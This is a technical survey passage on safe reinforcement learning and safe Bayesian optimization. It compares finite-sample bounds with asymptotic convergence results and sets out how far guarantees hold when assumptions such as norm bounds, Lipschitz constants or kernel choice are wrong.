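SBSRL needs a prior mean for the dynamics, for example from a simulator or earlier data, and the norm bound $B$ limits how far the true dynamics may be from that mean. It also needs at least one policy whose expected cost is at most $b - \Delta$ under every model in the initial confidence band, for some $\Delta > 0$. This slack $\Delta$ presumably has to be large enough to cover the sampling allowance. ActSafe instead assumes that it is given safe policies.

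The prior mean and the kernel must also be Lipschitz, and $\gamma_N^3$ must grow more slowly than the number of measurements $N$, which is essentially the condition ActSafe needs. Under these assumptions, Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SBSRL stays within the budget in every episode and finds a near-optimal policy after finitely many episodes.

SBSRL also explores differently from ActSafe. ActSafe explores for a fixed number of episodes before it optimizes the reward, so its early performance can be poor. SBSRL optimizes the reward from the start, but requires each trajectory to collect enough information. This constraint has no effect if the most rewarding policy is already informative enough. SageDynX uses a similar constraint in its planning problem. Neither guarantee limits regret, the total reward lost during learning, but Vignola and colleagues describe a 2026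 method by Wendl and co-authors whose regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

### Other assumptions, other bounds

*Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (2023) obtains much smaller counts by starting with systems without noise. In its basic setting, $x(t+1) = Ax(t)$, the learner has no inputs but chooses each trajectory's starting state. The state must stay in a known safe region under every matrix that is in the initial uncertainty set and fits the data so far. When trajectories last one step and the state has $d$ coordinates, an algorithm based on linear programming either recovers $A$ exactly from at most $d$ trajectories or proves that safe learning is impossible.

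Suppose, for example, that the state is a single number, the next state is $a$ times the current one, the safe region is $[-1,1]$, and the learner knows only that $|a| \le 2$. Starting at 0.5 is safe for every such $a$, and one measurement is enough to determine $a$. Without noise, starting at 0.0005 would work just as well. But with noise of scale 0.1, the error in $a$ from that start would be around 200, so the count of $d$ trajectories doesn't apply to noisy systems. For non-linear systems, the work shows how to compute safe starting states and fit a polynomial model, but it doesn't extend these exact counts to them.

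*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) studies continuous-time systems that are driven by random disturbances and observed at discrete times. It assumes an initial set of safe controls, which the learner enlarges using kernel-based confidence bounds. The paper also bounds the error of the learned model, and this error bound shrinks faster for smoother dynamics. The user can then use the model to check whether any given control is safe. There is no reward, so the bounds don't compare the learner with an optimal policy.

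### The three main guarantees compared

| | As and colleagues (ActSafe) | Prajapat and colleagues (SageDynX) | Vignola and colleagues (SBSRL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "safe" | Expected total cost within a budget in every episode | State and input inside permitted sets at every step | Expected total cost within a budget in every episode |
| What the bound counts | Episodes | Model updates, each after at most $H_c$ steps | Episodes, with a separate count of sampled models |
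| Resets | Yes | No | Yes |
| Noise | Gaussian | Bounded and conditionally sub-Gaussian | Gaussian |
| Comparison policy | Best policy within $E$ expansions of the safe seed | Best connected policy that keeps a margin $\varepsilon$ and returns to the safe region within $H$ steps | Best policy within the budget, as the stated goal |
| Effect of a longer horizon | Grows as $H^6$ | Exponential unless the policy pulls trajectories together | Sampling allowance grows as $H^2$ |

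## How do these bounds differ from asymptotic convergence in safe reinforcement learning?

Many theorems in safe reinforcement learning describe what happens if learning never stops. Let $e_n$ be the error after $n$ updates, for example the distance between the current policy's parameters and those of an optimal policy. A finite-sample bound has this form:

- For every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ there is a number $n(\varepsilon,\delta)$, which depends only on the class of systems, such that $P(e_n \le \varepsilon) \ge 1-\delta$ for every system in the class and every $n \ge n(\varepsilon,\delta)$.

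An asymptotic result has this form:

- For every system in the class, $P(\lim_{n\to\infty} e_n = 0) = 1$.

The asymptotic result implies that, for any one system, the error eventually stays below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. But the time this takes can vary without limit from one system to another, and the theorem gives no formula for it.

### How a convergence proof works

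Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, give a typical proof. They study constrained Markov decision processes, in which a policy with parameters $\theta$ should maximise an expected reward $J_r(\theta)$ while its expected cost $J_c(\theta)$ stays at or below a limit $b$. ActSafe has a constraint of this kind too, but requires it in every episode. Tessler and colleagues require it only of the final policy. They put a price $\lambda \ge 0$ on excess cost, which gives the Lagrangian

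$$\mathcal{L}(\lambda,\theta) = J_r(\theta) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\theta)-b\big).$$

The learner estimates gradients from trajectories and updates both quantities:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + a_k\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\lambda_k,\theta_k) + \text{noise}\big),$$
$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big\{0,\ \lambda_k + a'_k\,(J_c(\theta_k) - b + \text{noise})\big\}.$$

The price rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. The algorithm also keeps $\theta$ inside a bounded set. The two sequences of step sizes have to satisfy

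$$\sum a_k = \sum a'_k = \infty, \qquad \sum\big(a_k^2 + a_k'^2\big) < \infty, \qquad \frac{a'_k}{a_k}\to 0.$$

*Fast Compute for ML Optimization* (2026) gives the usual reasons for the first two conditions. Infinite sums let the parameters reach an optimum from any distance, and finite sums of squares control the noise. The noise contributes a martingale whose variance is at most a constant times $\sum a_k^2$. Since this sum is finite, the remaining noise has less and less effect. The third condition makes the price change much more slowly than the policy. For example, $a_k = k^{-0.6}$ and $a'_k = 1/k$ meet all three conditions, but the ratio $a'_k/a_k$ falls below 0.01 only after 100,000 updates.

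The proof then replaces the random updates with differential equations.

1. Treat the price as constant. With ever smaller steps and vanishing noise, the policy follows $\dot\theta = \nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\lambda,\theta)$, where time is the sum of the step sizes so far. $\mathcal{L}$ never decreases along a solution, so the policy approaches a stationary point $\theta(\lambda)$, where the gradient is zero.
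2. On the slower timescale, the policy seems to be at $\theta(\lambda)$ all the time. The price therefore follows $\dot\lambda = J_c(\theta(\lambda)) - b$, as long as it stays non-negative.
3. With probability one, the pair converges to a local saddle point of $\mathcal{L}$.

The policy that a safe reinforcement learning algorithm converges to may be only locally optimal. For example, a drone that has learned to hover in front of an obstacle may stay there if every small change to its policy makes a crash more likely.

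The limiting policy doesn't always satisfy the cost constraint either. To guarantee that it does, Tessler and colleagues assume that every local minimum of $J_c$ satisfies the constraint, and they set no upper limit on the Lagrange multiplier. They say that if the assumption fails, the policy may converge to a stationary point that violates the constraint.

The full algorithm, RCPO, also learns a critic that estimates future reward and cost, and updates it on a third, faster timescale. The critic uses a discounted cost, so the assumption becomes that every local minimum of the discounted cost satisfies the original constraint.

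### Safety before the limit

The theorem doesn't bound the cost of any policy used before convergence. The method relies on violations, because the penalty weight can rise only when measured costs exceed the limit. In one experiment by Tessler and colleagues, a simulated Mars rover had to reach a goal while keeping its probability of crashing below a limit, and the step size for the penalty weight was 0.000025. If the learner updates the penalty weight once per episode, raising it by 0.1 takes about 4,000 more crashes than the limit allows, which is acceptable only in simulation.

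Tessler and colleagues also trained six simulated robots whose average torque was supposed to stay below 25%. After a million samples, three exceeded the limit, at 25.2%, 26% and 26.7%. They describe the solutions as feasible or nearly feasible, which is fair for a limit meant to reduce motor wear but would be less reassuring for one meant to protect people.

The experiments didn't use the step sizes that the theorem requires, which must have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. The rover experiment used a constant step size for the Lagrange multiplier, so the sum of squares is infinite. In the robot experiments, this step size started at $5\times10^{-7}$ and was multiplied by $1-10^{-9}$ after each update, so the step sizes add up to only 500.

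### Convergence that takes too long

The differential equations also don't show how many updates it takes to advance their time variable, which is the sum of the step sizes. With steps of $1/k$, that sum is only 14.4 after a million updates and 21.3 after a billion.

Take gradient descent on $cx^2/2$ with these steps and no noise:

$$x_{k+1} = \Big(1-\frac{c}{k}\Big)x_k.$$

The steps satisfy the conditions, and $x_k$ converges to the minimum at zero for every $c > 0$, but convergence can be slow. The differential equation $\dot x = -cx$ has the solution $e^{-ct}$, which is about $k^{-c}$ because $t \approx \ln k$. For $c = 0.1$, reducing the error tenfold takes $10^{10}$ times as many steps. Starting from $x_1 = 1$, the learner reaches 0.1 after about 5 billion steps, or eight years at 0.05 seconds per step.

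Nemirovski, Juditsky and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Stochastic Approximation Approach to Stochastic Programming*, use this example with $c = 0.2$ and put the error after a billion steps above 0.015. The exact product is 0.0136, so their figure is slightly too high, but convergence is still extremely slow. With steps of $5/k$, the learner would reach the minimum in a single step. For the function $x^4$ and steps of $1/k$, their lower bound on the error implies that reducing the error tenfold from $x_1 = 1/6$ takes more than $10^{47}$ steps.

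An engineer who knows $c$ can avoid the problem by using steps of $\theta/k$ with a constant $\theta > 1/(2c)$. The mean squared error then falls as $1/k$, even with noise. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Stochastic Approximation Using Smooth Convex Envelopes* (2020) proves a similar result for a wider class of algorithms. It also finds that steps proportional to $k^{-\xi}$, with $\xi$ between 0 and 1, give a slower rate that doesn't depend on choosing the constant well.

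Nemirovski and colleagues recommend longer steps and averaging the iterates. They assume that the function is convex, that its gradient estimates have a root mean square of at most $M$, and that no permitted point is further than $R$ from the start. They prove that after $N$ steps, the function's expected value at the average iterate is within $RM/\sqrt N$ of its minimum. For $c = 0.1$ on the interval $[-1,1]$, starting at 1, $R$ is 2 and $M$ is 0.1. The function value at $x = 0.1$ is 0.0005, and the bound guarantees this value in expectation after 160,000 steps instead of 5 billion, without using $c$. However, the expected reward of a policy is generally not concave in its parameters, so the bound doesn't apply to Tessler and colleagues' problem.

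Even a theorem that gives the asymptotic rate and its constant may not specify how many samples are needed before that rate applies. Averaging is asymptotically optimal, but *Instance-optimal stochastic convex optimization* (2026) reports experiments in which it needed many more samples than the asymptotic theory suggests. The squared error multiplied by the number of samples grew as the problems became harder, although the theory predicts the same value for all of them.

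### Hard safety with convergence in the limit

*Sampling-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Suttle, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the subject of the previous sections. Its learner controls a non-linear system, never leaves a safe set $S$, and still has a convergence guarantee.

Many earlier methods used a safety filter, which replaces any unsafe input the learner proposes with the nearest safe one. This keeps the system safe, but the learner computes its gradient for the input it proposed while the system responds to the replacement, so the usual convergence proof no longer applies.

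Suttle and colleagues instead restrict the policy itself. Let $C(x)$ be the set of inputs that keep the next state in $S$, and let $\pi_\theta(u\mid x)$ be the probability density with which an unrestricted policy picks input $u$. The restricted policy is

$$\pi_\theta^C(u\mid x) = \frac{\pi_\theta(u\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(C(x)\mid x)} \quad\text{for } u\in C(x),$$

and zero elsewhere, where the denominator is the probability that the unrestricted policy picks a safe input. To sample from it, a computer can draw inputs until one lies in $C(x)$ and send only that one to the system. Safety then holds at every step with certainty, not just with high probability.

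The proof shows that the restricted policy is smooth enough for an existing theorem on policy gradients. Its log-density has the gradient

$$\nabla\log\pi_\theta(u\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(C(x)\mid x).$$

Suttle and colleagues assume that the first term is bounded and Lipschitz in $\theta$. The second term has the same properties because the volume of $C(x)$ never falls below a fixed positive value, which keeps the probability of a safe input away from zero. With step sizes that satisfy $\sum a_k = \infty$ and $\sum a_k^2 < \infty$, the parameters converge to the set of stationary points of the expected discounted reward.

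The algorithm has one gap. The theorem it relies on uses unbiased gradients, but the algorithm estimates the second term as a ratio of two averages over a fixed number of random inputs, which is generally biased. This is easy to fix. The second term equals the expected value of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(w\mid x)$ when $w$ is drawn from the restricted policy, so one extra draw from that policy on the computer gives an unbiased estimate.

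#### Is there a rate?

The theorem gives no convergence rate. In a remark after the theorem, the paper claims that on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples are enough for approximate stationarity with suitable step sizes, but it refers to another proof instead of writing out the argument.

The standard argument is short. Suppose that the gradient of the expected reward $J$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, that unbiased gradient estimates have a mean square of at most $G^2$, and that $J$ can rise by at most $\Delta_J$. With a constant step size $a$, the average expected squared gradient over $K$ updates is at most

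$$\frac{\Delta_J}{aK} + \frac{aLG^2}{2}.$$

The best choice of $a$ makes this $\sqrt{2\Delta_J LG^2/K}$, so $K = 2\Delta_J LG^2/\varepsilon^2$ updates bring it down to $\varepsilon$. For $\Delta_J = 10$, $L = 1$, $G = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is 20 million updates.

But a small gradient doesn't imply a good policy. In the earlier example with $c = 0.1$, the squared gradient at $x = 1$ is already 0.01 before the learner has moved. The bounds for ActSafe and SageDynX instead limit how much reward the final policy loses compared with a specified set of alternatives. Suttle and colleagues don't prove finite-time convergence to an approximately locally optimal policy, which they leave to future work.

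#### What the learner must know

Suttle and colleagues call their method model-free, but they assume that $C(x)$ is known at every state. Deciding whether an input belongs to $C(x)$ requires knowing where it would take the system. In their pendulum experiment, they calculate $C(x)$ from the exact equation of motion, including mass, length and gravity. In the quadcopter experiment, they use known values for the obstacle's position and shape and a known model of the motion. The learner only has to find a good controller, so the theorem doesn't cover safe exploration of unknown dynamics. Suttle and colleagues leave learning $C(x)$ to future work. Luo and colleagues learn a correction to the dynamics while enforcing a barrier condition, but their learner can leave the safe region by a small amount.

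The system also has to be able to remain in the safe set. For a car, the engineer has to exclude states from which it can no longer brake in time, since otherwise $C(x)$ becomes empty just before the crash.

A further assumption, that the states reachable in one step have positive volume, fails in both experiments. The pendulum has two state coordinates and one input, so the states it can reach in one step form a curve, which has no area. The quadcopter has the same problem, with four state coordinates and only two inputs. This probably matters little, because the assumption is there to make the objective well defined, and a discounted sum of bounded rewards is finite even without it.

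In the quadcopter experiment, a safety filter worked when the obstacle was absent or far away. When the obstacle was between the start and the goal, the filtered learner stayed safe but never reached the goal, while the restricted policy reached it. Both learners used PPO, a policy gradient algorithm, rather than the algorithm in the theorem.

### When one kind of result implies the other

A finite-sample bound for one fixed $\varepsilon$ doesn't imply convergence. Dann and colleagues point out that an algorithm with a PAC guarantee may fall short of the best policy's return by $\varepsilon/2$ in every episode. Many such algorithms do keep falling short, because they stop learning once they find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. ActSafe and SageDynX stop exploring in a similar way. A regret bound doesn't imply convergence either, since an algorithm with low regret may run the worst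 policy infinitely often if it does so more and more rarely.

Convergence does follow if one algorithm satisfies the bound for all accuracies at once, a property Dann and colleagues call Uniform-PAC. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and for every $\varepsilon > 0$ simultaneously, the number of episodes that lose more than $\varepsilon$ stays below a polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $\ln(1/\delta)$ and the size of the problem. For any given $\varepsilon$, only finitely many episodes then lose more than $\varepsilon$, so the loss goes to zero.

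Their algorithm for finitely many states, UBEV, achieves this with narrower confidence intervals. If the learner has tried an action $m$ times in a state, the interval's width is of order $\sqrt{(\ln\ln m)/m}$. Several earlier algorithms used $\sqrt{(\ln n)/m}$, where $n$ is the number of episodes so far. In those algorithms, the interval for an action the learner has stopped trying keeps widening until the action looks promising again, so the learner tries every action infinitely often.

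Uniform-PAC gives convergence with probability $1-\delta$. Convergence with probability one doesn't follow even if a single algorithm satisfies a finite-sample bound for every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. Suppose the errors $e_n$ are independent, and $e_n$ is 1 with probability $1/n$ and 0 otherwise. They satisfy such a bound with $n(\varepsilon,\delta) = 1/\delta$, but with probability one infinitely many of them equal 1. If $n(\varepsilon,\delta)$ grows only like $\ln(1/\delta)$, the probability of an error above $\varepsilon$ falls exponentially with $n$, and convergence with probability one does follow. In the regression with one unknown number and $\phi(t) = 1$, the error after $n$ measurements exceeds $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)/n}$ with probability at most $\delta$. If $\delta = 1/n^2$, these probabilities have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability one the error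 exceeds $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(2n^2)/n}$ only finitely often. This threshold goes to zero as $n$ grows, so the error does too.

Convergence on every problem in a class does not imply a rate that holds for the whole class. Gradient descent with steps of $1/k$ converges for every $c$ between 0 and 1. But with $c = 0.001$, the error after a million steps is 0.986, and for any number of steps there is a $c$ that leaves the error above 0.9.

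If the engineer knows that $c$ is at least some $c_0$, then $\varepsilon^{-1/c_0}$ steps are enough for every problem in the class. This is a finite-sample bound for the same algorithm, with almost the same proof, but it assumes that $c$ is at least $c_0$ instead of only that $c$ is positive. In the earlier theorems, the norm bound $B$, the Lipschitz constants and the controllability $\alpha$ have the same role as $c_0$. Musavi and colleagues prove a rate in $N$ but give no formula for its constants $s$ and $p$, so their result lies between asymptotic convergence and a finite-sample bound.

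### Finite bounds that are too large

For $c_0 = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this new bound is $10^{20}$ steps, which is too large to make the guarantee more useful in practice.

The same happens with a real algorithm. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees*, study constrained problems with finitely many states. Their algorithm uses a Lagrangian, like that of Tessler and colleagues, and has both a finite-sample bound and a convergence guarantee. For $X$ states, $A$ actions, and a policy that satisfies every constraint with slack $\Delta$, the number of episodes is of order

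$$\frac{X^{7/2}A^2H^{25}}{\Delta^7\varepsilon^7}.$$

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula gives about $10^{29}$ episodes for a tiny problem with ten states, two actions, ten steps per episode, a slack of 1 and an allowed loss of 1, which is a tenth of the highest possible reward. A simulator running a million episodes per second would need about $4\times10^{15}$ years.

For the same problem, Online-CRL, another algorithm in their comparison, has a bound of order $X^2AH^2/\varepsilon^2$, or 20,000 episodes, but no convergence guarantee. In a simulation of a simple problem, Kitamura and colleagues' algorithm converged to an optimal policy, while the baselines oscillated or violated the constraints. The algorithm's finite-sample bound doesn't explain this performance, and for a practical user it adds little to the convergence guarantee.

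### Results that cross the divide

Researchers have proved finite-time results for constrained reinforcement learning since at least 2020, mostly for problems with finitely many states. According to the comparison by Kitamura and colleagues, the linear programming algorithm in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni et al., 2020) has regret and total constraint violation at most of order $X\sqrt A\,H^2\sqrt n$ after $n$ episodes.

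The same work also gives a Lagrangian algorithm, but its guarantee is weaker because it lets episodes below the cost limit offset episodes above it. If the cost is 1 above the limit in one episode and 1 below it in the next, the total violation is zero by this measure, though half the episodes were unsafe. The linear programming algorithm's bound counts only the amounts above the limit. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022), by Ding and co-authors, proves finite-sample bounds for two Lagrangian algorithms that don't learn a model.

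Applying these bounds to a physical system means dividing its states into cells. With 100 cells per coordinate and 20 torque levels, the pendulum has 10,000 states and 20 actions. For $H = 20$ and an average loss of 0.1 per step, the linear programming bound requires about $8\times10^{13}$ episodes, or 2.5 million years at one second each. The bound of Kakade and colleagues for known features gave 224,000 episodes for the same target. Both figures ignore constants. The finite-state bounds treat each cell as unrelated to its neighbours, so data from one cell are not used to learn about the next.

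Other methods guarantee safety from the first step but not the performance of the final policy. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, fit a Gaussian process to unknown dynamics and compute regions that contain the future trajectory with high probability. Every plan must keep these regions inside the constraints and end in a set where a safe controller is available. If the learner finds no new plan, it can fall back on its old one, as in SageMPC. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extends the method and tests it on a pendulum and a cart-pole. The 2018 guarantee covers only safety, so a learner that never left the set with the safe controller would also satisfy it.

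| Work | Safety while learning | Guarantee about the learned policy | What the learner must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tessler and colleagues | None | Converges to a local solution, without a rate | No model of the dynamics |
| Suttle and colleagues | Certain at every step | Converges to a stationary point, with a rate claimed in a remark | The safe inputs at every state |
| *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, linear programming version | Total violation grows as $\sqrt n$ | Regret grows as $\sqrt n$ | A finite set of states and actions |
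| Koller and colleagues | High probability for the whole trajectory | None | A suitable Gaussian process prior and a safe terminal set |

### What asymptotic results offer in return

Policy gradient methods require much less knowledge of the system. They estimate the gradient of the expected reward by multiplying the observed reward by $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, which contains the derivative of the policy but not of the dynamics. The dynamics may therefore be unknown and even discontinuous, as when a walking robot's foot hits the floor and the foot's velocity changes abruptly. The engineer doesn't have to supply a kernel, a norm bound or a noise scale.

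These methods also scale better. Tessler and colleagues trained neural-network policies for robots as complex as a simulated humanoid, using a million samples for each. The networks stay the same size as data accumulates, whereas an exact Gaussian process fitted to a million points needs a matrix with $10^{12}$ entries, which takes 8 terabytes in double precision. Kitamura and colleagues note that Lagrangian methods are more popular in practice than linear programming because they adapt to high-dimensional problems.

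The approach of Suttle and colleagues may be a useful compromise where engineers understand a system well enough to rule out danger but not well enough to optimise its performance. The sets of permitted inputs don't have to be exact. For the quadcopter, Suttle and colleagues used the largest rectangle that fits inside the true set, which excludes some safe inputs but admits no unsafe ones. A rough model with generous margins could presumably supply such sets, while the learner improves its controller on the real system, where it can also account for effects the model leaves out.

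## Which assumptions can be checked, and what fails if they are false?

The finite-sample bounds for unknown dynamics rely on assumptions, such as a norm bound and a noise scale, that an engineer usually has to supply before taking any measurements. Data can often show that one of these assumptions is false but can rarely show that it is true. For example, if a learner assumes that noise never exceeds 0.1, a single disturbance of 0.2 refutes the assumption, but a million disturbances below 0.1 don't rule out a larger one at the next step.

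| Assumption | Use in the proofs | What fails if it is false | Can a user check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right kernel or features | Makes a valid confidence band possible | Safety and accuracy | Partly, because data can reveal a poor fit |
| Norm bound $B$ | Sets the width of the band | Safety and accuracy | Not in general |
| Lipschitz constants | Limit how errors grow along a plan | Safety margins and sample count | Sometimes, from physics |
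| Constant dynamics | Old data stay valid | Safety and accuracy | Data can reveal drift |
| Bounded domain | Limits the information gain | Sample count | Usually, before learning |
| Fully observed state | Keeps noise out of the model's inputs | Safety and accuracy | Yes, from the sensors |
| Noise bound or scale | Sets the noise part of the band and the safety margins | Safety and accuracy | Typical size yes, rare extremes no |
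| Safe seed | Starts the safety proof | Safety from the first step | Often, by earlier tests |
| Steering inside the safe set | Lets the agent begin its next plan | Completeness of exploration | By simulation, under plausible models |
| Target connected to the seed | Lets the safe set grow to the target | Quality of the final policy | Not in general |
| Exact planning | Finds informative plans, or proves that none is left | Accuracy and final performance | A plan yes, the absence of plans rarely |
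| Check of all plausible models | Certifies a plan as safe | Safety | Only for some methods |

### An underestimated norm bound

Suppose that a learner explores a line, that the unknown safety function is

$$q(z) = 3k(0,z) - 3k(\ell,z),$$

and that $k$ is the RBF kernel with length scale $\ell$. The function is positive to the left of $\ell/2$ and negative to the right, and its RKHS norm is 2.66. The learner starts at $z=0$ and measures $q(0) = 1.18$ with negligible noise, so $\sqrt{\beta_n}$ is just $B$. The lower edge of its confidence band is then non-negative up to the distance

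$$r = \ell\sqrt{\ln\left(1+\frac{1.18^2}{B^2}\right)}.$$

| Assumed $B$ | Certified as safe up to | Band at $z=\ell$, where $q=-1.18$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $0.69\,\ell$ | −0.48 to 1.91 |
| 2.7 | $0.42\,\ell$ | −1.43 to 2.86 |
| 27 | $0.04\,\ell$ | −20.8 to 22.2 |

With $B = 1.5$, the learner may go to $0.69\,\ell$, where $q$ is −0.51. It cannot detect this problem from its one measurement, which is consistent with $B = 1.5$ because the smoothest function through the measured point has a norm of only 1.18.

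The sample count also no longer guarantees accuracy. The learner still stops within $n^*$ measurements, because the counting argument doesn't use the measured values, and it stops earlier with a smaller $B$. But the true function may lie outside the band, so a width below $\varepsilon$ doesn't imply an error below $\varepsilon$.

An engineer can't just choose a huge $B$ either. In the earlier example with a linear function on the unit disc, raising $B$ from 1 to 10 raises the limit for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ from 17,000 to about 408,000 measurements. In the present example, with noise of scale 0.1 and $B = 27$, the learner can't certify even its starting point until it has measured there several times.

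### Hand-tuned β

The bands in the theorems are often too wide to be useful, so programmers replace $\sqrt{\beta_n}$ with a small constant. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) list implementations of SafeOpt and related algorithms that set it to 2, 3 or 4. They say that every implementation they know of uses such a heuristic, which voids the safety guarantee. These implementations have worked well on real robots, but tuning the constant means trying values until failures stop, and SafeOpt is meant for applications where no failure is acceptable.

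To see whether this matters in practice, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with RKHS norm 10 and ran each algorithm 10,000 times on each function. They set the permitted failure probability to 1% for the versions with a computed band.

| Version | Runs that never start exploring | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\beta_n} = 2$ | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% |
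| Computed band, $B = 2.5$ | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% |
| Computed band, $B = 10$ | 30.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Computed band, $B = 20$ | 68.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Lipschitz constant only | 0.02% | 0% | 0% |

The theorem guarantees a failure rate of at most 1% for every function, not just on average. For $B = 2.5$ the average is below 1%, but an engineer with one machine may have the function with the highest failure rate. The correct $B$ prevented all failures but left nearly a third of the runs stuck at the start, and doubling it left two thirds stuck.

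Their first remedy is the computed band, which replaces the information gain $\gamma_n$, a worst case over all possible data, with the information in the data actually collected. SageDynX uses the same kind of band. Such a band removes one reason for hand-tuning but still requires $B$.

Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive $B$ from realistic prior knowledge in non-trivial cases. For many kernels, one can write the norm as an integral over the function's frequencies that penalises high ones. This helps intuition, but an engineer who knows a drone's mass and top speed can't calculate $B$ from them. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for control, and adds that one therefore can't currently ensure that algorithms of this type are safe in practice. Newer methods, including the one for learning unknown dynamics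 in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025), still assume a known $B$.

### Using a Lipschitz constant instead

The last row of the table is a second remedy, called LoSBO. It certifies a point $z$ from a measurement $y$ at $z'$ if

$$y - E - L\lVert z-z'\rVert \ge 0,$$

where $E$ bounds the noise and $L$ is the Lipschitz constant. The Gaussian process only chooses where to measure, so users can tune $\beta_n$ freely without affecting safety. If $L$ and $E$ are correct, safety holds with certainty.

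In the example above, the true $L$ is $2.65/\ell$. With that value, LoSBO certifies $0.45\,\ell$, slightly more than the GP band with $B = 2.7$. With $L = 1.5/\ell$, it certifies $0.79\,\ell$ and enters the unsafe region, so LoSBO is just as vulnerable to a wrong $L$ as the GP band is to a wrong $B$. Fiedler and colleagues prefer $L$ because it is a rate of change, which engineers can relate to what they know about a system.

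Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that $L$ is usually unknown too and about as hard to estimate as $B$. Whether this is true seems to depend on what the function describes. For the pendulum's dynamics, the length of the rod gives the Lipschitz constant of the gravity term. But SafeOpt is often used to tune a controller, and performance can change very abruptly with a controller's settings. Tokmak and colleagues give the example $x(t+1) = a\,x(t)$, which is stable for $a = 0.9999$ and unstable for $a = 1.0001$. Starting from 1, the state after 100,000 steps is about 0.00005 for $a = 0.9999$ and about 22,000 for $a = 1.0001$.

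LoSBO also gives up SafeOpt's finite-sample guarantee on exploration, although its safety condition is easier to interpret. SafeOpt's proof relies on the model and the safe set growing together. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO could fail to explore properly in unusual cases, though it did well in their experiments.

### Estimating the norm from data

The norm of the smoothest function through the data is a lower bound on the true norm, and it approaches the true norm as the data become dense. In *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) use this to estimate the true norm by extrapolation for kernels of finite smoothness, such as Matérn kernels. They fit a curve $c_1 - c_1'h^b$ to the squared norm, where $h$ is the spacing of the measured points, and use $\sqrt{c_1}$ as the estimate. For example, squared norms of 4, 7 and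 7.75 at spacings $h$, $h/2$ and $h/4$ fall short of 8 by 4, 1 and 0.25. A curve with $c_1 = 8$ and $b = 2$ fits them, so the estimate is $\sqrt8$, or about 2.83.

The theory requires the function to be somewhat smoother than the kernel demands. It then gives the form of the curve but not its constants, which the method has to fit. A narrow spike between measured points would still go unnoticed. A second version of the method estimates an upper bound but also relies on fitted constants. Wenzel and colleagues assume that the function can be evaluated safely and without noise, which is realistic for a controller computed offline, but neither is possible for a learner exploring an unknown machine. They exclude the RBF kernel and say that no general solution exists yet. *Non-asymptotic confidence regions on RKHS. The Paley-Wiener and standard Sobolev space cases* (2025) likewise calls estimating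 the norm in general RKHSs a major challenge.

Tokmak and colleagues estimate $B$ from noisy data during exploration. At each iteration they generate 1,000 random functions that agree with the measurements up to noise, and compute the norm of each. They discard the largest norms, nearly 80 of them, and use the next largest as $B$, unless a separate neural-network estimate is higher. If the true norm is a random draw from the same distribution as the other 1,000, then we can be 99% confident that this $B$ is large enough with probability at least 90%. The band fails with probability 1%, which brings the safety probability to 89%.

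The estimate was too low for two of 200 test functions. For a function of norm 5, SafeOpt made unsafe choices with $B = 1$ and missed the optimum with $B = 25$. The new method stayed safe and found the optimum. It also tuned the controller of a real pendulum over 30 iterations without an unsafe trial. But the synthetic test functions were random sums of kernels, much like the functions the method generates, so these tests mostly cover cases in which its assumption roughly holds.

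That assumption is strong, as Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge. The true function is fixed, so treating its norm as a draw from a chosen distribution puts a Bayesian prior on the norm. This replaces a guess about one number with a guess about a distribution, with the advantage that it adapts to data. To combine iterations, the proof uses the smallest estimate so far, although the printed pseudocode uses the largest. With the smallest, one estimate that is too low affects the rest of the run, so the claimed 90% for all iterations together is harder to justify than 90% for one.

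### The wrong kernel or a missing feature

A bound on the norm only makes sense if the function belongs to the kernel's RKHS. With an RBF kernel, even a small error in the length scale can violate this. A one-dimensional bump $e^{-z^2/(2a^2)}$ has the squared norm

$$\frac{a^2}{\ell\sqrt{2a^2-\ell^2}}.$$

The three bumps look nearly the same, but the norm is 1.26 for $a = 0.75\,\ell$, 2.36 for $a = 0.71\,\ell$, and infinite for $a = 0.70\,\ell$, so no $B$ is large enough for the last one.

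A wrong length scale does less harm with a Matérn kernel. On a bounded region, changing the length scale changes the functions' norms but not the set of functions. Overestimating the length scale by a factor $c$ raises the norm by at most a factor $c^\nu$, which is 8 for $c = 4$ and $\nu = 3/2$. This increase can still invalidate the norm bound $B$. Safety violations occurred when Fiedler and colleagues used a Matérn length scale four times too large and kept the $B$ of the original kernel.

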